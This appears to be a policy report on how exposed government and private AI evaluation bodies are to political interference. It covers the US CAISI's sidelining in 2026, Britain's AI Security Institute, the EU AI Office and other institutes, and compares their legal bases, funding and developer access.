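The loss of an organisation often matters less than the number of closures suggests. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, examined 26 major organisations that governments had closed and found that the legal structures or assets of 21 continued in other institutions. For example, the UN's refugee agency succeeded the International Refugee Organization. The monitors in North Korea and Syria also had successors, which fits this pattern, but such data would not include those monitors because they were only parts of an organisation.

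International organisations also tended to survive when the dominant power in their region left, according to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, although the risk of death rose with the share of members that left. Many of the departing powers later came back, often after reforms. This gives WTO members who fear an American exit some reassurance, but the data stop in about 2015, and few of those powers can have mattered as much to their organisations as the United States does to world trade.

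### What a designer can use

Legislators don't choose agency structures at random, which makes all the survival results hard to apply. Congress has more reason to insulate an agency if it expects a hostile president. Such an agency starts with powerful opponents, so a simple comparison would understate how much insulation helps. But only a strong coalition can pass that kind of law, and the agency may owe its survival to the coalition instead of its structure. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) reduced the problem by comparing organisations that all dated from President Roosevelt's New Deal, when the same party controlled the government during a single economic crisis. The organisations' initial features still seemed to matter. However, whoever designed these agencies had reasons for giving one a board and another a single head, and those reasons could also have affected how long the agencies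 survived.

The survival studies also offer little guidance on how to keep an agency working. The Merit Systems Protection Board existed throughout the five years in which it could not decide an appeal, so it would count as surviving in data like Lewis's. Insulation may raise the risk of paralysis, because a board with several Senate-confirmed seats is harder to abolish than an ordinary bureau but easier to leave without a quorum. Piper and Lewis found some signs that vacancies did more harm in insulated agencies, though they had too few cases to be sure. None of these studies tests whether a fixed quorum, a holdover rule or a default appointment keeps a body working.

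The American estimates are also old. Lewis's data cover agencies before 1998, when most commissioners with removal protection could expect courts to uphold it. *Trump v. Slaughter* took that protection away from most commissions in June 2026 but left other kinds of insulation, such as a place outside the cabinet departments. Lewis's overall estimate doesn't show how much removal protection and other insulation each contributed to agencies' longer survival. Measuring the ruling's effect will take years, because researchers can't estimate a new hazard rate until a fair number of agencies have been terminated.

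## What has happened to the US government's AI testing centre?

Like most AI safety institutes, the centre that tests advanced AI models for the US government doesn't need a quorum, and its head doesn't need the Senate's approval. But in 2026 the Trump administration limited the centre in other ways. It removed a new director after four days, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments and gave part of its remit to other agencies. The centre continued testing, so it was sidelined more than paralysed.

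### Three names in three years

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI days earlier, and the institute was to handle much of the testing and guidance it called for. In 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers. It also drafted guidelines and worked jointly with its British counterpart, according to NIST.

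President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended its requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The institute survived because the Commerce Department, not the order, had created it. But no statute established the institute, so the department could change it without asking Congress.

The department did so that June, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that he also shifted its mandate towards national security risks and foreign AI. This change of name and function would arguably count as the end of the Safety Institute in Lewis's survival study, although much of its testing work continued.

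Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an executive order directing the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre then took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its official list of tasks is almost the same as the one Lutnick announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". By 30 September 2026 NIST had also retitled its general page on AI, first published in 2017, as *Super intelligence*.

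### What the centre does

Under the voluntary agreements, American developers let the centre's staff examine their models, sometimes before release. NIST describes these tests as unclassified and focused on "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

It also tests foreign models for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence. It often doesn't need the developer's agreement, because many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. In 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that the Chinese company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

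The rest of its work covers guidelines, voluntary standards and representing American interests abroad, including guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The last task is an odd one for an evaluator, because the same office must look for faults in American models and defend them from foreign regulators.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists many tasks for the centre, but IFP points out that the plan only recommends them. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no federal agency or leading AI company has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

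Well before 2026, the centre also depended on its parent department to release its findings. A former State Department official who led American AI diplomacy wrote in Just Security that the centre tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them.

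### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's head in April 2026, and the White House had him removed four days later. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". No statute established Burns's post, so he had no fixed term or protection from removal.

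Chris Fall, an adviser at the Commerce Department who had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him and resigned in July after three months. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, but he also wrote that Fall had resigned. A department official cited in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) said the appointment had been interim from the start. An interim appointment would explain Fall's short tenure at least as well as an ousting would.

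Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks. Sixteen weeks later there still wasn't one, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

An acting head keeps the centre running, but Raman also has to run the whole of NIST, which has a budget of $1.85 billion. Burns's removal may also have made the job harder to fill. Many of the people who know how to test these models have worked for the few companies that build them, and they now have to wonder whether a former employer's quarrel with the White House could end the job in its first week. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector.

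### The order to stop publishing

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. It also assigned the testing of models' hacking abilities to a classified process under the Treasury secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the results.

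A week later, news broke that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. They were reportedly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

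The pause covered whole reports, although the reasonable concerns behind it justify leaving out only the dangerous details. A detailed account of how a model finds software flaws could help an attacker, and a government setting up a classified process might not want another office publishing on the same subject.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on similar grounds. In a letter dated 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he backed the administration's security aims and the NSA's part in them, but asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

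CAISI still published some work during the pause. On 17 July CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found that the model was as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. That month CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, also jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model.

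Both reports were about Chinese models, so officials had probably exempted such models from the pause, either as a group or case by case. Even these reports had apparently narrowed. In August, Khanna complained that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration's own Action Plan had asked for such research. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

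If an evaluator publishes only on foreign competitors, readers have some reason to treat its reports as trade promotion. The GLM-5.2 assessment doesn't deserve that suspicion, since it says the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. But without comparable reports on new American models, outsiders can't check whether the centre is as frank about those.

### A small part in the decision on Anthropic's models

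On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours. The security concern, which the department did not disclose at first, was apparently a narrow "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Five Democratic senators set out this sequence in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

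The centre exists to assess how dangerous a model is and how much a particular jailbreak matters. It also belongs to the department that imposed the controls. Yet Transformer describes its part in the decision as peripheral. The centre seems to have tested the model days before the model went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But he was not among the seven officials Politico listed as having weighed in on the White House's first response. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday. The pressure to restore access came mainly from Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

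Some of this is normal. Another part of the Commerce Department administers export controls, and political leaders are entitled to reject an adviser's advice. The harder problem is that nobody outside the government knows what the centre's tests showed. They may have supported the controls or shown that the jailbreak was trivial. The five senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and what role the centre and other agencies play in such decisions.

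The June executive order may matter more in the long run than this one episode. Losing an argument about one model doesn't prevent the centre from winning later ones, but the order gives the classified testing of hacking abilities to other agencies, and cybersecurity is one of the three risks named in the centre's mandate.

### An informal line to the White House

The Associated Press reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre and instead referred to the new Super Intelligence Force, which the president had announced on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

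Critics fear that the White House could politicise judgements about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy on such powerful technology. Defenders think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

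The defenders have a point. Distance from the White House had not protected Burns's job or the centre's reports, and in June it had left the centre with little influence over a decision in its own field. An office that the president's advisers know and consult might do better. But if staff know that the White House will read their findings first, they may start writing with that reader in mind. No one has reported that this has happened or that anyone has altered a finding.

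No law made the centre independent, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. The president could have openly moved it under a White House office. An informal arrangement is harder to oversee because it may leave Congress with no order to read and no named official to question.

### The budget, and two ways to compare it with Britain's

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) shows that this came out of $55 million for all of NIST's work on AI. The centre received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The words "up to" set a ceiling but don't guarantee that the centre gets the full amount.

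The centre also had a $10 million loan covering fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. IFP adds half of the loan to the appropriation, for a total of about $15 million in fiscal 2026. The loan's purpose was somewhat narrower than the centre's full mandate, but IFP counts it because the work overlaps.

Comparisons with the British institute differ mainly because some count the loan as part of the American budget and others don't. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much. The two sources roughly agree on the British budget, since eight times $10 million (without the loan) is $80 million and six times $15 million (with it) is $90 million.

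IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of the budget that the British government spends on its institute. That looks too high, because the US federal government spends roughly four times as much as the British government, which would put the figure nearer $350 million. By either figure, the American centre is small for the size of its government.

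The administration has sought to increase the centre's funding. For fiscal 2027 the president requested $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of advanced models and more work on Chinese ones. Kratsios told the House hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources." IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. But the loan ended with fiscal 2026, so the centre would have a third less to spend if the appropriation stayed at $10 million.

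### Two bills to put the centre into law

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, is behind both main proposals. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish the centre in law and leave its work largely unchanged. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a much broader draft that Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would also have the centre license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would audit AI developers.

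| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Inside NIST | In the Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Who chooses the head | The commerce secretary, through an under secretary | The commerce secretary |
| Fixed term or removal protection | None | None |
| Money authorised | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees |
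| Publication of the centre's tests | Optional | No duty |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |
| Latest known status | Approved by committee in June 2026 | Discussion draft |

Transformer argues that a statute would help insulate the centre from political influence and make it harder to sweep away. The second claim is stronger, because under either law a commerce secretary could no longer close the centre simply by deciding to, at least until the law expired. But neither text would have stopped the White House from having Burns removed. Neither includes a clause limiting the director's removal, though the drafters could have tried one, because *Slaughter* left open whether lower-ranking officers such as the director can be protected.

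Neither text would have prevented the publication pause. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the director "may" publish an evaluation if they consider it appropriate. The act requires the centre to publish its standards and guidelines, but not its test results. The broader draft requires periodic summaries of the private auditors' findings, with whatever redactions the director thinks necessary to protect trade secrets, national security or public safety.

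Both texts also bar the centre from publishing any information a developer has provided, unless the developer agrees. Companies are unlikely to share secrets without a promise like this, but a developer could argue that it also covers the results of tests that relied on confidential access it gave the centre. The centre can test an open-weight Chinese model without receiving anything from its developer, so the clause might help make permanent the pattern of July 2026, when the only new assessments were of Chinese models.

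The bills would do more for the centre's influence. Each would require the White House to include the centre's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and would let the director send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. Under such a rule, Fall could have claimed a place in the discussions about Anthropic's models from the start. The rule would be easy to evade, though, because a few senior officials can settle a matter among themselves before any formal process begins.

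The broader draft partly bypasses the centre by giving companies duties that would not depend on what the White House let the centre say. Developers would have to publish the results of their own catastrophic risk assessments when they released a new advanced model. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' incident reports, and could sue developers that broke the rules for up to $1 million per violation per day.

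The draft would also let the centre charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend the money without an annual vote, which would protect it from a hostile Congress better than the shorter bill would. But the director "may" set fees, and so could choose not to, which is the weakness Vought used at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

Supporters of a move out of NIST disagree about where the centre should go. Some lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in American products. The coalition behind ARI's letter praises NIST as a trusted and impartial institution with more than a century of technical work. Moving the centre directly under the commerce secretary, as the broader draft seems to intend, could give it more weight in the department but end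 its association with NIST. Under the shorter bill, the secretary "may" study a move elsewhere in the department but does not have to.

Congress had passed neither bill when the latest reports on them appeared. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte called $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. By late July the bill was still moving towards a full House vote. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

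The broader draft is less likely to pass. It would override many state AI laws, and Transformer reports that most Democrats found that part too sweeping, which all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

### Why this was sidelining

The centre kept working during the months when it lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish. Two people familiar with its role told Transformer that its testing and research had continued as before. It finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model came out and about a month after the publication pause began. It completed the joint study of Kimi K3 later in July, around the time Fall resigned. The labour board, by contrast, went months without publishing a decision when it lost its quorum.

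A permanent director and a larger budget would help the centre test more models, but would not make its findings public or give them more weight in a decision like the one on Anthropic's models.

However, most of the direct evidence that testing continued dates from July or earlier. The Associated Press mentions departures from the centre but doesn't say how many. When a commission loses its quorum, the date is known and people with cases before it soon notice. But if the centre's testing slowed or stopped while its reports were withheld, people outside the government might not find out for a long time.

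## How exposed are the other bodies that test AI?

Most of what the Trump administration did to CAISI needed no vote in Congress. Other governments could do much the same to their own AI testing bodies, though some would find it harder. Five questions help judge how exposed each body is: what law stands behind it, who appoints its head, who pays for it, why developers let it test their models, and which single decision could stop it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, says an institution's resilience depends partly on avoiding single points of failure and having more than one body able to do the work.

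### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI has no statute of its own. Rishi Sunak's government set it up in November 2023 as part of the science department. Later ministers have changed its name, its scope and its place in government without a parliamentary vote.

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced in Munich on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. When the institute opened, the government had also asked it to study social harms such as bias and misinformation.

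In July 2026 Ruth Anderson, a minister in Andy Burnham's new government, said the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. The institute's website has not been fully updated, and its page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), published on 30 November, still places the institute in the science department. Kyle and Burnham both seem to have wanted the institute to do well, but a hostile minister could use the same freedom to narrow its remit or merge it into another body.

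The government also chooses the institute's leaders, and no law gives them a fixed term. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are its directors. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her appointment in September. Leung was already the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart, partly because of such ties.

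UK AISI gets £66 million per financial year, by its own account, and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. It has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised it another £120 million, nearly two years' worth of its present budget, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury gave that as a total, so it is unclear how much the yearly budget will rise. Parliament votes on departments' money every year, and a later chancellor could cut the institute's share without changing any law.

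After winning the 2024 election, Labour planned to give the institute a legal basis. In November 2024 Kyle said that a bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. But when an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister answered that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems, at the point where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative plans, contained no AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026). By October the institute itself was saying that it had no wish to impose requirements on developers (AI Security Institute, *Towards technical best practice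 for frontier AI development*, 2026).

A statute would probably protect the UK institute less than a similar one would protect CAISI, because a British government usually has the Commons majority to repeal it.

### Seventeen days without early access

Developers voluntarily let UK AISI test unreleased models, partly because the tests are useful to them. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from CAISSI. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

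Three months later the arrangement broke down when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the request came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who had also been involved in the pause on CAISI's reports. One reason, according to a senior official, was "Because they're American companies". The other was to secure American systems before foreign partners saw the models, which is a fair concern with models that are good at hacking.

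Anthropic appears to have complied, although the reports describe a request rather than a legal order. It offered its Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, reported that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month. The company had little room to refuse the request. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to cut off all its foreign users, and by July the administration was deciding which companies could have new models from either developer, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

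The White House then withdrew its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported in October that developers could again share models with the institute before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, from the first press report of the request on 24 September to the first report of its withdrawal on 11 October. Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 before that first report, so the interruption was probably longer.

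The institute kept its staff, its budget and the prime minister's backing throughout, and none of them could get it the model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access. They suggest, for example, that it help British AI auditing companies and build on Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. The US government could not easily stop this work. But the work would not replace testing before release, because once a model is public, attackers can look for its flaws at the same time as the institute.

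### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission can demand access to a model and punish a developer that refuses. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU and makes the Commission responsible for enforcing them, which it does through its AI Office.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can require documents from a developer. If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model and request access to it, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

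The European AI Office is less secure than its powers. The Commission created it by a decision in January 2024, before the AI Act became law, and appoints its head from among its own officials. The office started with about €46.5 million from existing EU programmes. By 2025 it had more than 125 staff, but they work for the Commission, which can move them elsewhere. The Commission would still have to enforce the Act if it broke up the office.

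Taking away the office's powers would require a new EU law. The Commission would have to propose it, and the European Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, would have to agree. A single hostile government could neither pass such a law nor block the appointment of the office's head.

The Commission could much more easily leave the powers unused. The Act says that it "may" evaluate a model, so a Commission that wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington could choose not to evaluate any. The Act also doesn't require developers to submit every new model for testing before release. UK AISI, which has no powers, has often seen models earlier than a body relying on the Act could demand to.

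### National authorities that governments were slow to name

National authorities enforce the AI Act for most AI products other than general-purpose models, and a government can delay enforcement by not naming its authorities. By 2 August 2025, every member state had to designate at least one authority to check products on the market and one to oversee the organisations that certify them.

Many governments missed the deadline. Italy passed a law in September 2025 that gave the work to two existing agencies. Germany held an early election in February 2025, and its cabinet did not approve a bill designating the Federal Network Agency until February 2026. The AI Act has banned certain uses of AI, such as some forms of social scoring, since February 2025, but these bans are of limited use in countries where no authority has clear power to impose fines.

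These delays look more like slow legislating than sabotage. The Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to comply, but such cases often last years. The AI Office can still supervise general-purpose models when a national authority is missing, because that job belongs to the Commission.

### South Korea, Japan and Canada

South Korean law provides for an AI safety institute but does not require anyone to keep it open. Under the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, the science minister "may" operate such an institute.

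The Korean institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research centre and relies on government money. The AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks and to report to the minister, who can also investigate suspected violations. This gives the government a legal right to some information, but the institute has no right of its own to test an unreleased model. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which would do little to deter a large developer.

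Japan's institute has operated since February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the industry ministry. Japan's 2025 AI law mostly promotes research and use, and does not establish the institute or require developers to give it access to their models.

No law establishes Canada's institute either. The government launched it in November 2024 in the industry department, with C$50 million over five years. A bill to regulate high-impact AI systems had been before Parliament since 2022, but it died in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament suspended. A hostile government could close the institute without announcing it, by letting the five years run out and putting nothing in the next budget.

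### The network of institutes

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network dropped "safety" from its name a year later, as its British and American members had already done. It has no treaty and no authority over developers. Members pay for their own work, so an opponent could not close the network by cutting a central budget.

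The network depends heavily on a few members. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each of the ten members did in the three joint tests the network had published. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Singapore and Britain, for example, led a 2025 test of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for that test and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record of them running a model. The EU's AI Office ran models in the joint tests, but on tasks that others had designed.

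If Britain or Singapore withdrew, the remaining members could still meet and share methods, but their joint tests would probably suffer. The documents don't show whether Kenya's institute could have run the tests if asked, so the network may have more spare capacity than the division of work suggests.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research and reports on it every year. Developers can't stop this work by withholding their models, because the panel doesn't test them, but withholding them can leave it with less research to review.

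The UN General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025. The secretary-general then proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly can appoint by majority, so the American objection did not block the appointments. Under the WTO's consensus rule, it would have kept all 40 seats empty.

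The panel's members serve for three years, so it will need new appointments in early 2029. A future secretary-general could delay them by not proposing anyone. Its funding is also vulnerable, because it relies on voluntary contributions and the UN secretariat's existing resources, and the United States is supposed to pay more of the UN's regular budget than any other country.

A separate review, the *International AI Safety Report*, has advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations but relies on one national institute for much of its administration. Nine of the 14 secretariat members listed in the second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) are from UK AISI. The writers had full control of the content, but a British minister could remove most of their support staff without consulting the other governments.

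### Independent verification organisations

A president cannot dismiss the head of a private evaluator, and its budget does not need a parliamentary vote. This is part of the appeal of independent verification organisations, which *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes as licensed, independent groups of experts that check whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and trustworthiness.

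Several US states passed laws about them, or about similar auditors, in 2026:

- California will let a state agency designate verification organisations, but does not require any developer to use one.
- Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five organisations. A company whose system they have verified can use that as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit.
- Illinois will require large developers of advanced models to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028.
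- Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether the idea is useful.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Licensing would give private evaluators some of the weaknesses of a government body. If the department licensed nobody, or only evaluators it expected to be lenient, the assessments would stop or mean little, even though the law still required them.

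Kalkar and colleagues worry more about developers. Evaluators need models, logs and technical documents that mostly belong to the company under evaluation, so the company largely decides what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring independent evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. There are already disagreements over what those evaluators may publish.

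The paper proposes taking these decisions away from the company. An oversight body would judge what information an evaluation needs, and an arbitrator with binding powers would settle disputes. If a developer still withheld something important, the evaluators could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, rather than give the developer a clean result. All four researchers belong to a foundation for independent evaluation, so they have some interest in the field's growth. Nobody has yet tried the full scheme on a large AI developer, and it would need a law to make the arbitrator's rulings enforceable.

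Adan and colleagues look at the same dependence from the evaluator's side. They distinguish control over the design of a test from control over its infrastructure, which includes computing power, data, money and access to the model. An evaluator controls its infrastructure only if the provider can't withdraw it at will. A grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, while free credits from an AI company count only in part. (Even governments accept such credits. OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply up to £200 million worth of them to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is twice the public money that HM Treasury announced for it.)

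The paper applies this distinction to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Teams that designed a test but did not control its infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the researchers had to work from published documents. A private evaluator that tests unreleased models is in much the same position as those teams, because it can have excellent methods and its own computers but no models to test.

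### Why a developer's consent is so easy to withhold

A private evaluator that loses a donor can look for another, but if a company refuses to give it access to an unreleased model, it can't get that model from anyone else.

Evaluators also have to renew a developer's consent far more often than their funding. Kalkar and colleagues stress that a finding applies only to the version the evaluators examined. Suppose an evaluator has a three-year grant and tests every model from a developer that releases one every two months. During the grant, it needs the donor's agreement once and the developer's agreement 18 times.

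A developer can deny outside evaluators access without having to dismiss anyone or defend a budget cut. It can say that the release schedule is too tight, offer two days instead of three weeks, or hire a different evaluator, and the public may never learn that anyone asked. Some refusals will be justified, since outside access does create a risk of leaks, and that makes unjustified refusals harder to spot.

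Evaluators can still test a model as ordinary customers after its release. But companies can close their accounts, and Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Access to open-weight models is more secure, because a developer can't take back a downloaded copy.

Developers have reasons to agree to testing. It can find expensive mistakes, and a favourable report from a respected evaluator may reassure customers. Illinois will add a legal reason in 2028. Its law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developer, but doesn't name a public body to designate them. Developers will presumably be able to choose among qualified auditors, so they could still turn away the one they fear most.

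### The bodies compared

| Body | Law behind it | Who appoints its head | Who pays | Why developers give access | Decision that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None of its own | The government | The government, from money voted yearly | Goodwill and useful findings | A minister changes its remit, or developers withhold models, perhaps at Washington's request |
| EU AI Office | The AI Act for its powers, a Commission decision for the office | The Commission | The EU budget | Legal duty, backed by fines | The Commission leaves the powers unused |
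| National authorities under the AI Act | The AI Act and national laws | Depends on the country | Mostly national budgets | Legal duty, for products on the market | The government names no authority, or gives it no money |
| South Korea's institute | The AI Basic Act, which permits it but does not require it | The research centre that hosts it | The government | Mostly goodwill | The science minister stops operating it |
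| Japan's institute | None of its own | The government | The government | Goodwill | The government changes its remit or funding |
| Canada's institute | None of its own | The government | The government, under a five-year plan | Goodwill | The government does not renew the money |
| Network of institutes | None | No single head | Its members | Through its members | The members that run the tests leave |
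| UN scientific panel | A General Assembly resolution | Its members choose two co-chairs | The UN and voluntary donors | It reviews research and needs no access | The secretary-general proposes no new members, or a majority rejects them |
| Private evaluators | Ordinary company or charity law, plus a licence in some states | Their own boards | Donors and clients, including developers | Consent, or a duty to have an audit | The developer declines the test |

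## Which design features would keep an AI evaluation body working?

Most proposals for making AI institutes durable begin with a statute, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI has. A bill by two US senators would authorise CAISI in law, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* recommends permanent authorisation and well-paid, nonpartisan experts. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants an independent agency outside the department. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), the Tony Blair Institute urged the British government to give UK AISI legal independence, warning that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had become less effective because it never got its planned independence.

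Whether an AI evaluation body keeps working depends more on which duties, payments and successors its statute fixes in advance than on simply being established by statute. The Federal Election Commission and the labour board both had statutes when they stopped working.

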